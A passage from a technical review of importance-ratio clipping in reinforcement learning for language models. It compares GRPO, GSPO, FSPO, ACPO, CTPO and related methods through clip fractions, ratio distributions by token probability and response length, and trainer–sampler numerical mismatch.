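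*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper from Alibaba's Qwen team that introduced GSPO, is the main source comparing GRPO's clip fraction with that of a method that clips whole responses. The team trained a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on reasoning tasks, with four minibatches per batch. The clipping limits were 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO, and 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO. GSPO clipped about two orders of magnitude more tokens than GRPO, and trained more efficiently.

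### One ratio for a whole response

Written out, GSPO's geometric mean for a response of T tokens is

s = exp( (1/T) · Σ log r_t )

The clipped objective has the same form as before, but with s in place of r and one advantage for the whole response. The clip therefore either removes the gradient of every token in the response or leaves all the tokens' gradients with the same weight.

Zheng and colleagues chose the whole response as the unit because the reward also applies to it. GRPO weights each token according to its own ratio, and they say the resulting differences within a response add noise that builds up over long responses.

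"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" (GSPO) also gives a practical reason for replacing token ratios with sequence ratios. The team trained a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response changed, which made token ratios jump. To get GRPO to converge, the team had to record the experts that the old policy used and reuse them when computing the current probabilities. This reduces how much the token ratios change, so it probably lowers GRPO's clip fraction in such runs. GSPO did not need this step.

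If token log-ratios were independent with standard deviation σ, their average over T tokens would have a standard deviation of σ/√T. At σ = 0.03, that is 0.003 for 100 tokens and 0.0003 for 10,000, which is why GSPO's clip range is so narrow.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, describes two mistakes in clipping ratios for whole responses. Applying the token-level range of ±0.2 to s, the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, clips about 0% of responses. Applying the same range to the product of the token ratios, with no correction for response length, clips about 100%.

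A single token can still push a whole response over the limit. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states that changing some of the log-ratios shifts log s by the sum of the changes divided by T, the number of tokens in the response. If the upper limit is 1.0004 and a 4,000-token response starts at s = 1, the changes have to add up to 1.6 to reach the limit. One token that becomes five times as likely is enough, even if the other 3,999 don't change. In a 100-token response, one token has to become only 4% more likely.

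Large changes in token probabilities can also cancel out. Suppose half the tokens in a response have a ratio of 1.5 and the other half 0.667. Then s is 1 and GSPO clips nothing, although every token is outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2. GSPO's clip fraction therefore depends on the net change in a response's probability and is a poor measure of how much individual token probabilities have changed.

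### Clip rates by response length

*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao et al., 2025) examines how response-level clipping depends on length. In 217,454 responses from one training run, the standard deviation of the summed token log-ratios grew roughly as σ√L, where L is the number of tokens in the response and σ was estimated at 0.0304. The distribution of the sums was close to normal within two standard deviations, with slightly heavier tails beyond.

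The FSPO paper compares three rules for clipping S. The first clips the product of the token ratios to a fixed range of 0.6 to 1.667. This baseline is called RLOO, after an algorithm that treats the whole response as one action. The second is GSPO with its usual limits. The third is the paper's own method, FSPO, which clips S at ±0.03·√L, so the limit grows with length at the same rate as the standard deviation of S.

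If S is normal with mean zero, the probability that it lies outside symmetric limits of ±b is 2Φ(−b/(σ√L)). For RLOO, b is log 1.667, or 0.51. For GSPO it is about 0.0004·L, using the upper limit on both sides as Mao and colleagues do. The formula then gives these out-of-range shares of responses:

| Response length in tokens | Standard deviation of S | RLOO | GSPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.48 | 29% | 84% | 32% |
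| 1,000 | 0.96 | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 1.92 | 79% | 41% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 3.04 | 87% | 19% | 32% |

Mao and colleagues logged clip fractions on Qwen3-8B-Base that followed the same pattern, rising with response length for RLOO, falling for GSPO and staying fairly flat for FSPO. As they expected, the levels differed from the formula's predictions because the PPO objective clips each response on only one side, depending on the sign of its advantage.

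The zero mean is hard to reconcile with theory, because the ratio e^S must average 1 over responses sampled from the old policy, for any fixed new policy. If S is normal with variance σ²L, its mean must therefore be −σ²L/2, which is −0.46 at 1,000 tokens and −4.6 at 10,000. Mao and colleagues instead found means that were small compared with the spread. This may be because the optimizer had already trained on the responses, making some more likely and others less likely, so the new policy was not independent of them. The table is best read as a guide to the trend, and its last row is the least certain.

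Mao and colleagues measure this unevenness with a length reweighting error, defined as half the average of |q(L)/q̄ − 1|, where q(L) is the fraction of length-L responses that are not clipped and q̄ is the mean of q(L). The error equals the fraction of unclipped responses that would have to change length to restore the original mix of lengths. For responses of at least 1,000 tokens, the error was 0.162 for RLOO, 0.264 for GSPO and 0.037 for FSPO. GSPO's gradient came disproportionately from long responses, and RLOO's from short ones.

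In the RLOO runs, responses eventually grew very long and full of filler. Mao and colleagues suggest that this happened because clipping removed the negative signal from long wrong answers. Their RLOO baseline also used dual clipping at a ratio of 3, which can have this effect. The one-sided mask alone would not, since a wrong answer that has become more likely keeps its gradient. With σ = 0.0304 and a mean of zero, dual clipping would remove the gradient from about 13% of wrong responses at 1,000 tokens and 36% at 10,000, so their explanation is plausible for long responses.

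### Why GSPO's figures are so much higher

GSPO's clip fraction is two orders of magnitude higher than GRPO's largely because GSPO limits the average over each response, while GRPO limits each token. In the invented batch at κ = 0.1, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.029 over all tokens, close to the 0.0304 that Mao and colleagues estimated. With a limit on each token, 0.18% of that batch is out of range. With GSPO's limit on the average, the formula gives 68% for responses of 1,000 tokens and 19% for 10,000, which is 100 to almost 400 times as high for the same amount of movement.

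Zheng and colleagues instead argue that GRPO's token-level gradients must be noisy, because GSPO trains more efficiently while clipping far more tokens. GSPO's better training curves may be evidence for this, but the clip fractions add little, since a difference this large would appear even if the gradients were equally good.

They also report that adjusting the clip ranges did not change the order of magnitude of the gap. This can be true only for moderate adjustments. In the invented batch, narrowing the token range from ±0.2 to ±0.1 raises the out-of-range share from 0.18% to 2.1%, which would shrink the gap from two orders of magnitude to about one.

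Three sets of logged GSPO clip fractions are available as numbers, and all are lower than the formula gives. Yang and colleagues found that GSPO clipped an average of more than 11% of tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and more than 15% on Qwen2.5-14B. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) reports that a run with ε = 0.0004 clipped 9.5% of responses on average, ranging from 0% to 17.2% during training.

Two corrections bring the formula's values down to about this level. For responses of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the formula gives an out-of-range share of 68% to 41%. If the direction of movement were unrelated to the advantage, about half of those responses would be masked. In the GSPO runs by Yang and colleagues, only 43.5% and 47.6% of responses had a nonzero advantage, and the others can't be masked. Applying both corrections gives a masked share of roughly 9% to 16%. The models, lengths and settings differ between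 the papers, so the agreement is rough. Among responses with a nonzero advantage, GSPO's clip masked about a quarter to a third in the two runs.

If GSPO also masked 10% to 15% of tokens in the runs by Zheng and colleagues, a gap of two orders of magnitude would put GRPO's clip fraction at roughly 0.1% to 0.15%. This estimate is inferred from separate runs, but it is close to the 0.18% that the model gives at κ = 0.1.

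### The reported figures side by side

A dash marks a missing value. The two numbers in a clip range are the distances of the lower and upper limits from 1.

| Source and method | Model and task | Clip range | Updates per batch | Learning rate | What the figure counts | Clip fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, PPO | Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, preference training | — | 2 | 10⁻⁶ | how often the clip acts on the loss | under 5% on average |
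| Zheng and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 0.2 / 0.27 | 4 minibatches | — | clipped tokens | about a hundredth of GSPO's |
| Zheng and colleagues, GSPO | same model and tasks | 0.0003 / 0.0004 | 4 minibatches | — | tokens in clipped responses | about 100 times GRPO's |
| Yang and colleagues, GSPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | — | — | — | masked share of tokens | over 11% on average |
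| Yang and colleagues, GSPO | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | — | — | — | masked share of tokens | over 15% on average |
| *Rethinking GSPO* | — | 0.0004 | — | — | clipped responses | 9.5% on average, 0% to 17.2% |
| Mao and colleagues, RLOO | Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 0.4 / 0.667 | 4 minibatches | 10⁻⁶ | clipped responses, by length | rises with length |
| Mao and colleagues, GSPO | same model and task | 0.0003 / 0.0004 | 4 minibatches | 10⁻⁶ | clipped responses, by length | falls with length |
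| Mao and colleagues, FSPO | same model and task | 0.03·√L on the log-ratio | 4 minibatches | 10⁻⁶ | clipped responses, by length | nearly flat |

No row gives an exact clip fraction for a method that clips individual tokens. The closest is the upper bound from Ahmadian and colleagues, which is given without a value for ε. Zheng and colleagues plot the GRPO and GSPO fractions and describe only the gap between them in the text. Mao and colleagues also plot their fractions as curves. Yang and colleagues plot the fractions for GRPO and DAPO, and give numbers in the text only for GSPO.

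The rows also differ in what they average over. GSPO clips short responses more often than long ones, so the share of clipped tokens should be lower than the share of clipped responses. Two GSPO runs that clip in the same way could therefore have different clip fractions if one is averaged over tokens and the other over responses.

### What a logged clip fraction can establish

A clip fraction measures how often ratios reached the clipping limit at the logged training steps. It doesn't measure whether reaching the limit affected the trained model, and published comparisons don't show a consistent relationship between clip fractions and training results.

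Yang and colleagues scored their models on three sets of competition problems, sampling 32 answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.6 | 31.3 |
| DAPO | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| GSPO | 43.3 | 33.5 |
| DCPO | 45.2 | 39.0 |

GSPO clipped the most. It beat GRPO and DAPO on the 7B model but was more than five points behind DAPO on the 14B model. DCPO, the method Yang and colleagues propose, clipped about a tenth as many tokens as GRPO and DAPO and scored highest on both models, though it led DAPO by only 0.1 points on the 14B model.

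DCPO's low clip fraction does not mean that its policy moved less, because wider limits clip fewer tokens for the same movement. DCPO keeps (r − 1) times the token's new probability within a set bound, which gives rare tokens a wide range, up to a maximum ratio of 10. It also changes how it computes advantages and averages the loss, so its scores do not depend on the clip alone. In a separate test on the 7B model, Yang and colleagues added only the new limits to GRPO, and the result still outperformed GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

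Mao and colleagues tested whether looser clipping of long responses could explain FSPO's results. For a 10,000-token response, FSPO allows a ratio of up to about 20, compared with 1.667 for RLOO. They trained RLOO with a much wider fixed range, which leaves nearly all short responses unclipped. It did no better than ordinary RLOO and was sometimes worse. FSPO had the highest average score on the 8B model at the end of training, 49.0 against 47.1 for GRPO, 46.8 for GSPO and 46.1 for RLOO. These results suggest that which responses are clipped matters more than how many, but the evidence is weak because there was only one random seed and the gaps were two or three points.

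The clip fraction also resets with every batch, because the denominator of the ratio comes from the policy that generated that batch, so it doesn't measure how far the policy moves over a whole run. In two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy ended far from its starting point, with a KL divergence of around 50 in one run and 85 in the other, summed over responses of at most 53 tokens. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred these models' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

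These runs sampled a million responses in batches of 512, or about 1,950 rounds. If a divergence of 85 had built up evenly, each round would have added about 0.04 per response, or 0.0008 per token. That per-token divergence corresponds to a typical log-ratio of about 0.04, below the upper clipping limit of 0.18 at ε = 0.2. A policy can therefore drift this far from its starting point with few tokens reaching the limit in any one round.

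## Measured ratio distributions and the role of low-probability tokens

A clip fraction is one number for a whole batch, and few papers break it down by token. Those that do find that most ratios stay very close to 1, and that low-probability tokens are the most likely to have ratios far from 1. These tokens also produce the largest gradients, so the clip acts most often on the tokens with the most influence on the update.

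### The shape of the distribution

The average ratio in a batch carries little information because in theory it should be near 1. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) tracked whole-response ratios during GRPO training and found an average of about 1.0004, with differences between responses. The paper argues that ratios above 1 on good responses amplify their updates, so that GRPO learns more from good responses than from bad ones. An average excess of 0.04% is too small to do this alone, so any such effect must come from the differences between responses or tokens.

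The spread of the ratios matters more than their average. With κ = 0.07, the value implied by the ACPO regression, half of the ratios in the earlier hypothetical batch of likely, middling and rare tokens lie between about 0.997 and 1.003, and 99.9% lie between about 0.86 and 1.17.

This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning its extreme values lie further out than those of a normal distribution with the same typical spread. In the invented batch, the 99.9th percentile of the absolute log-ratio is about 51 times the median, compared with 4.9 times for any normal distribution centered on zero. Each of the three groups in the batch is close to normal by assumption, so the heavy tail comes entirely from mixing likely tokens, whose ratios hardly move, with rarer ones. The rare 5% of tokens account for 53% of the variance.

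A single extreme token can greatly increase the mean squared ratio (the second moment) while barely changing the quantiles. Suppose a batch has 10,000 tokens, all with a ratio of 1 except one with a ratio of 100. The mean squared ratio is about 2, so the effective sample size falls to about 50%, but the clip fraction is only 0.01%. Logging only the clip fraction would therefore give almost no sign of the problem.

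*From log π to π* (2026), which proposes a GRPO variant called DGPO, plotted token probability against ratio in the final minibatch. The tokens at both limits of the clip range mostly had low probability. The width of the distribution also depended on how the algorithm treats tokens that reach a limit. GRPO, which gives them no gradient, had the narrowest distribution. GPPO, a variant that gives them a gradient whose relative weight grows without bound, had a very wide one, and its training eventually collapsed. The ratios logged in a run therefore partly depend on the clip.

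### Spread by token probability

The lemma described earlier predicts that the variance of the ratio is proportional to (1 − π)². To test this, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* sorted 54,173 tokens into 20 bins by probability and regressed the logarithm of the ratio's variance on the logarithm of 1 − π. The fitted curve is

Var(r) ≈ 0.00501 · (1 − π)^1.90

with an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14 and an R² of 0.91. The standard deviations that follow from the curve show how far each kind of token is from leaving a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2:

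| Token probability | Standard deviation of the ratio | Distance to either limit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.057 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 49 |

The paper does not define the ±0.14, but it equals one standard error for a regression on 20 points with an R² of 0.91. A 95% interval would then run from about 1.6 to 2.2, which easily includes the predicted value of 2 but also includes 1.7.

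The measurement gives little information about the rarest tokens. If the 20 bins have equal width, all tokens with probabilities below 0.05 share one bin, and we can't tell from the fit whether the ratio spreads more widely for a token at 0.0001 than for one at 0.01. The sample is also small: 18 responses could supply it at 3,072 tokens each, the maximum response length in the paper's mathematics runs. The paper doesn't state how many training runs the tokens came from, or which stage of training.

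A second plot in the paper adds entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over its vocabulary at a given position. Clipped tokens were concentrated where both the token's probability and the entropy were low. Both are low when the sampler draws an unlikely token although the model strongly favors another. For example, if the sampled token has probability 0.05 and one other token has the remaining 0.95, the entropy is about 0.2 nats. If the remaining 0.95 were instead spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000, the entropy would be about 11.5 nats.

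The lemma explains this pattern once we restore S, its factor for how concentrated the remaining probability is. The variance of the ratio is proportional to (1 − π)²(1 + S), so the standard deviation is up to 41% larger in low-entropy contexts, where S is close to 1. This changes the clip rate substantially because the clipping limits lie in the tails of the distribution. If the change in each logit has a standard deviation of 0.07, the ratio for a very unlikely token falls outside the range of 0.8 to 1.2 about 0.5% of the time when S is 0 and 4.3% of the time when S is 1.

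### Rare tokens and the size of the gradient

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025; not the Yang group that proposed DCPO) made the first detailed measurements of how token probability affects the gradient, in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with GRPO on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where the solver must work out who is lying. They divided the tokens into four groups by probability, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and averaged their results over 10 random batches.

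The gradient norm was roughly proportional to 1 − π. A follow-up experiment took single steps using only some of the tokens, to see which ones drive the update. A step using only tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all tokens in nearly the same pattern as a full step, while a step using only tokens above 0.75 gave a clearly different pattern. The probabilities of likely tokens changed more when the step used only rare tokens than when it used only likely ones. This supports the earlier inference that most of the change in a token's probability comes from updates for other tokens, through shared weights.

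These steps used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻³, whereas training runs normally use Adam. The plots of probability changes leave out the most extreme 1% of values, so they show the bulk of the distribution but not its tail.

The dependence on 1 − π comes from the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits, described earlier. The length of this vector is

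(1 − π) · √(1 + S)

with the same S as above, so it lies between 1 − π and about 1.41 times that. Yang, Luo and colleagues prove that the gradient at every layer stays within fixed multiples of 1 − π, as long as no layer stretches or shrinks a signal without limit. On this account, a token at 0.05 has a gradient 19 times as large as one at 0.95 with the same advantage and S.

The lemma gives the standard deviation of the ratio as the same expression multiplied by the size of a typical logit change. The two match because, for a small change in the logits, the change in the ratio is the dot product of that change with the same gradient vector. The tokens that affect the weights most are therefore also the ones whose ratios move most easily, so any fixed clip range will tend to mask them first.

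Yang, Luo and colleagues measured how often tokens with positive advantage became more probable after one training step. The share fell as token probability rose, to slightly below 50% for tokens with probability above 0.75. For these tokens, the direction of the probability change is practically unrelated to the advantage, so about half of those that leave the clip range should have moved against their advantage and kept their gradient.

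Two proposed remedies are to give rare tokens a smaller advantage and to update on tokens with probability below 0.5 before updating on the rest. On the puzzles, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, these improved on plain GRPO by 35.9% and 38.5% respectively, and by 46.2% together. In the ACPO paper's runs, with two updates per rollout, the combined remedy scored lower than DAPO on mathematics (an average of 33.4 against 38.7) and Countdown (65.8 against 73.3), but slightly higher on questions about tables. The dominance of rare tokens reverses when each rollout gets many more updates.

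The ACPO paper also measured gradient norms. Tokens with a probability below 0.2 gave a gradient with 409% of the norm of the full gradient, and tokens above 0.8 gave 50%. If these gradients were parts of the full gradient, the tokens between 0.2 and 0.8 would need a norm of at least 259% to cancel the excess. More likely, the program averaged each group's gradient over that group's own tokens, so 409% measures influence per token. A group with 10% of the tokens would then contribute 41% of the full norm, about as much as a group with 80% of the tokens at 50%. Low-probability tokens have more influence per token, but whether they dominate the total depends on how many there are.

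### Clip rates by token probability

Only the ACPO paper reports clip rates separately for tokens of different probability, sorting tokens into five probability bins and tracking the clip fraction in each during training. It compares two clipping rules while training Qwen2.5-7B on ORZ-57K, a set of mathematics problems, with 16 updates per rollout and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The run labeled DAPO used only that method's wider upper limit, with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.3.

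Under the DAPO range, the clip fraction was 35% to 50% for tokens with probability below 0.4 and 5% to 15% for tokens above 0.8. A batch-wide average hides this difference. If 90% of the tokens were above 0.8 and 10% were below 0.4, the logged clip fraction would be between 8% and 18.5%, although the low-probability tokens lost their gradient (or left the range) at several times that rate.

The paper doesn't specify whether it counts all out-of-range tokens or only the masked ones, but the out-of-range share seems more likely. A masked share of 50% would require nearly every rare token to be out of range, unless rare tokens almost always moved in the direction of their advantages.

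These rates are far higher than the fitted variance curve predicts. With the standard deviation of 0.067 from the table, fewer than 0.1% of tokens with probability 0.05 would have ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.3. κ would have to be about 0.33 to 0.45, five to six times the regression value, for the log-normal model to put 35% to 50% of tokens with probability 0.2 outside that range. The regression must describe a much smaller policy change than the clip rates do.

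The top bin departs even further from the theory. A token with probability above 0.8 can't reach a ratio of 1.3, so every out-of-range token in that bin must have lost at least a fifth of its probability. At κ = 0.45, the exact identity with normally distributed log-odds shifts predicts this for 3.6% of tokens at 0.8 and about 0.3% at 0.9, but the measured share was 5% to 15%. The probabilities of some likely tokens must therefore have changed much more than the lemma allows.

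Likely tokens can make up most of the clipped tokens because they are numerous. In the batch with 90% of its tokens in the top bin, those tokens would be 56% to 73% of the clipped tokens. This seems to conflict with the plot in *From log π to π*, where the tokens at the clipping limits were mostly low-probability. Both results can hold if the batches had different mixes of tokens or the policies had moved by different amounts.

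ACPO replaces the fixed range with a separate one for each bin:

ε_b = 0.2 + 3σ_b

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the ratios in bin b of the current minibatch. Its clip fraction stayed below 20% in every bin. A low rate is guaranteed by the rule itself. Chebyshev's inequality states that at most one ninth of any set of values, or 11%, can lie three or more standard deviations from their mean, whatever the distribution. As long as the mean ratio in a bin is within 0.2 of 1 and the paper's cap of 3 on ε_b doesn't apply, the out-of-range share can't exceed 11%. ACPO's even clip rates therefore don't show that its policy moved less than DAPO's.

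Gradient variation and benchmark scores are better evidence of whether ACPO's rule helped. Under DAPO, the standard deviation of the gradient rose above 0.02 for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 around steps 600 to 800, while under ACPO it stayed below 0.005 in all bins. With 16 updates per rollout, ACPO averaged 38.7 over six mathematics benchmarks and DAPO averaged 36.0. With two updates, ACPO averaged 39.9 and DAPO 38.7.

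The paper does not report how many training runs these results are based on. Its significance tests use sample sizes of 8 and 32, which match the number of answers sampled for each benchmark problem. The tests therefore appear to account for randomness in evaluation but not for differences between training runs.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, also argue that a fixed clip range is too strict for rare tokens, but they plot the overall proportion of clipped tokens, not clip rates by token probability. In their runs on Qwen3-8B-Base with eight updates per rollout, GSPO and DAPO clipped several orders of magnitude more tokens than DCPO and GMPO. Their own method, RIPO, was in between.

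The argument for RIPO's variable clip range is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To second order, a sampled token with old probability q and ratio r contributes ½·q·(r − 1)² to this divergence. At a ratio of 1.2, the contribution is 0.016 for a token with probability 0.8 and 0.0002 for a token with probability 0.01. RIPO equalizes the contributions at the clip boundary by setting the clip range to ε = √(δ/q). At the default δ of 0.05, ε is 0.25 for the first token and 2.24 for the second.

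ACPO and RIPO both widen the clipping range for rare tokens, but for different reasons and by different amounts. ACPO follows the measured spread of the ratios, which is nearly constant for token probabilities below 0.05 according to the lemma, while RIPO's range keeps widening as the probability falls. Relative to the spread in the lemma, RIPO's upper limit is tightest for tokens with a probability of about one third, so it would clip tokens of middling probability most often from above. A breakdown of clipping by token probability would test this.

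The evidence on uneven clip rates comes from only one model family, on mathematics, at 16 updates per rollout. The other experiments in the ACPO paper use Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, arithmetic puzzles and questions about tables, and the paper warns that its results may not carry over to other families such as Llama. Neither the ACPO paper nor the puzzle measurements by Yang, Luo and colleagues cover preference training, where short responses and a learned reward could produce a different mix of tokens.

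### The direction of the clipped gradient

Clipping may also change the direction of the update if it removes the gradients of some tokens more than others. The ACPO paper measured this by comparing the usual clipped gradient with an on-policy gradient, which it obtained by combining the samples into a single step. The on-policy gradient's norm was 98% of the clipped gradient's, but the mean angle between the two gradients was 47.4°.

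This angle compares two sets of directions rather than two vectors. For each weight matrix, the procedure arranges each gradient as a matrix and finds the 128 directions in the layer's input space along which it is strongest. It then computes the 128 principal angles between the two sets, which pair the directions from best to worst match. An angle of 0° means that the two gradients share a direction, and 90° means that they don't overlap there. The paper averages the 128 angles, and then averages over the layers' projection matrices.

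The other comparisons in the paper give the number some scale. Each angle in the table is measured against the full clipped gradient.

| Gradient compared | Mean principal angle |
|---|---|
| Tokens with probability below 0.2 | 27.8° |
| Responses with negative advantage | 28.0° |
| Responses with positive advantage | 40.5° |
| Tokens with probability above 0.8 | 42.9° |
| On-policy gradient | 47.4° |
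| Same objective with a higher upper limit | 1.3° |

Two unrelated sets of 128 directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the width of Qwen2.5-7B, would have a mean angle of about 81° between them. The clipped gradient therefore overlaps substantially with the on-policy gradient, but it overlaps more with its own component from likely tokens alone.

The ACPO paper attributes the 47.4° turn in the gradient to the clip, which mostly removes rare tokens with widely spread ratios, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. In ordinary training, the clipped gradient is computed after the weights have already moved, and from a minibatch that holds only some of the responses. Either difference could turn the gradient without any clipping. Switching to a higher upper limit turned it by only 1.3°, so the tokens just above the usual limit have little effect on its direction. The comparison also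 lacks a control, such as the angle between two on-policy gradients from different samples.

The angle measure ignores sign, so a gradient and its exact opposite would have an angle of 0°. It also gives the weakest of the 128 directions the same weight as the strongest. The paper presents its findings on direction as diagnostic evidence, without a theory to explain them, and does not report the number of runs.

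### From token ratios to the ratio of a whole response

Clipping each token separately also leaves out how small changes build up over a response. The token's own ratio ignores that the current model may also be more or less likely to write the text before it. The correct weight for the token at position t is therefore the product of all the ratios up to t:

R_t = r_1 · r_2 · … · r_t

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proves that weighting the token at each position t by the cumulative ratio through t gives an unbiased gradient when each token has a correct advantage. The weight omits ratios after position t because their product averages 1 given any preceding tokens, so including them would only add noise.

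A response's ratio can be extreme even when the ratio of every token is close to 1. Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens and an average log-ratio of −0.005, or a ratio of about 0.995 per token. The log-ratios sum to −10, so the ratio for the whole response is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. The current model is about 22,000 times less likely than the old policy to write that response, yet every token could be well inside the clip range, which would make the clip fraction zero. GSPO's geometric mean for the response would be 0.995, far below its lower limit of 0.9997.

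An average per-token log-ratio of −0.005 does not require an unusual change in the policy. The expected log-ratio is about minus half its variance, so this average corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. With the smaller standard deviation of 0.0304 that Mao and colleagues estimated, the sum of the log-ratios over 2,000 tokens would have an expected value of −0.92 and a standard deviation of 1.36. Response ratios between 0.1 and 1.5 would then be ordinary.

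If token ratios are independent and each has variance v, the mean squared ratio of a response with T tokens is (1 + v)^T. When the standard deviation of the token ratios is 0.0304, the effective sample size is 99.9% of the actual sample size for weights on single tokens and about 16% for weights on whole responses of 2,000 tokens. At a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 99% for single tokens and about two billionths of the actual size for whole responses, so a few responses would carry nearly all the weight in any realistic batch. GRPO's token-level ratio avoids this problem but ignores changes in the probability of the preceding text.

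*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* measured the cumulative ratio R_t in Qwen3-4B while training it on mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens in which it could write and run Python code. At training steps 50, 100 and 150, the standard deviation of log R_t grew roughly as the square root of the token position t, as it would if the token log-ratios were independent. If they were positively correlated throughout a response, the standard deviation would eventually grow in proportion to t, so any such correlation must be weak.

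A fixed clip range on the cumulative ratio therefore clips late tokens more often than early ones. With limits of 0.5 and 5, the clip rate was close to 0% for early tokens and rose to as much as 20% for late ones. The paper's method, CTPO, sets the limits at exp(−0.025√t) and exp(0.05√t), where t is the token's position. This allows ratios from 0.78 to 1.65 at position 100 and from 0.33 to 9.4 at position 2,000. CTPO's clip rate stayed between about 5% and 10% at all positions.

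On Qwen3-14B, CTPO averaged 58.8 over four sets of competition problems with a clip range that widens with position, and 55.7 with a fixed range. GSPO averaged 55.5 and GRPO 54.6. Most of the gain over GSPO thus came from varying the clip range with position, though the paper reports no repeated training runs, and GRPO beat CTPO on one of the four sets, 51.5 to 48.0.

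## Ratios that differ from one before any update

The clip fractions and ratio distributions so far mostly reflect changes in the weights. If the denominator is the probability logged by the sampling engine, numerical mismatch between that engine and the trainer can also move a ratio away from 1 before the first update. The mismatch is tiny for most tokens, but on mixture-of-experts models it alone could put about 5% of tokens outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2.

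### Why two engines give different probabilities

Both engines calculate the same function, but they round at every step. Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the two engines' results for a logit fall on either side of a rounding boundary, the rounded logits differ by 0.125, which changes the ratio of a rare token by 13%. Between 32 and 64 the spacing is 0.25, and a single rounding step can give a ratio of 1.28.

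The small differences that push a result over a rounding boundary often come from the order of additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) illustrates this with a 4-bit format that can represent 2 and 3 but nothing between them. There, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, because 2.5 rounds down to 2. A GPU adds up thousands of products in every layer, and the shape of the input affects the order of the additions. The input shapes differ because the sampling engine writes one token at a time for a changing mix of requests, while the training engine processes whole responses at once.

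The order of additions can change even within one engine, because a different batch size can change how the GPU divides up a calculation (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*). The probability that a sampling engine assigns to a token can therefore depend on which other requests share the batch.

The engines also run different kernels, the GPU programs that carry out operations such as attention. Inference engines use libraries built for fast generation, such as FlashInfer, which training engines can't use. Marek and Ryabinin add that two independent codebases can contain different bugs, which are hard to detect when they change the outputs only slightly.

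Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences because each layer activates only the few experts with the highest scores. A tiny difference in the scores can make the two engines send the same token through different experts. This changes the layer's output by much more than a rounding error, and the change carries through all later layers.

Some developers accept a larger mismatch to speed up sampling by quantizing the sampler, which means storing its numbers in 8 or even 4 bits. Earlier work cited in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that FP8, an 8-bit format, speeds up generation by about 30%. FP8 can represent so few values that the software first scales each array of numbers by its largest entry. If one scale covers a whole array, a single outlier leaves few distinct values for the other entries. Separate scales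 for rows or for blocks of 128 × 128 entries reduce the error but save less time.

Even without quantization, the trainer and sampler may use different precision. In *Defeating the Trainer-Generator Precision Mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) study a setup in which vLLM generates in BF16 while the trainer computes gradients in FP32, so copying the weights from trainer to sampler rounds them.

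### The size of the mismatch on dense and mixture-of-experts models

Yu and colleagues made the largest direct measurement by loading the same weights into vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library, both in BF16. They compared the two engines on about 12 million sampled tokens for each of two models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which uses a mixture of experts, and Qwen1.5-14B, a dense model without experts. They excluded tokens whose probability rounded to exactly 1 in either engine, because their log-odds are infinite. This removed 3.7% of the tokens for the dense model and 0.5% for the mixture-of-experts model. The table shows the absolute log-odds shift between the engines.

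| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.165 | 0.599 |
| 99th percentile | 0.336 | 1.055 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.693 | 2.044 |
| Largest | 2.13 | 19.38 |

These values can be converted into first-step ratios using the identity that links log-odds shifts to ratios. The denominator is the sampling engine's probability. Each cell gives the ratio for a downward shift, then for an upward shift of the same size.

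| Shift | Token at 0.05 | Token at 0.5 | Token at 0.9 | Token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.336 (dense, 99th) | 0.72 / 1.37 | 0.83 / 1.17 | 0.96 / 1.03 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 0.693 (dense, 99.9th) | 0.51 / 1.90 | 0.67 / 1.33 | 0.91 / 1.05 | 0.99 / 1.01 |
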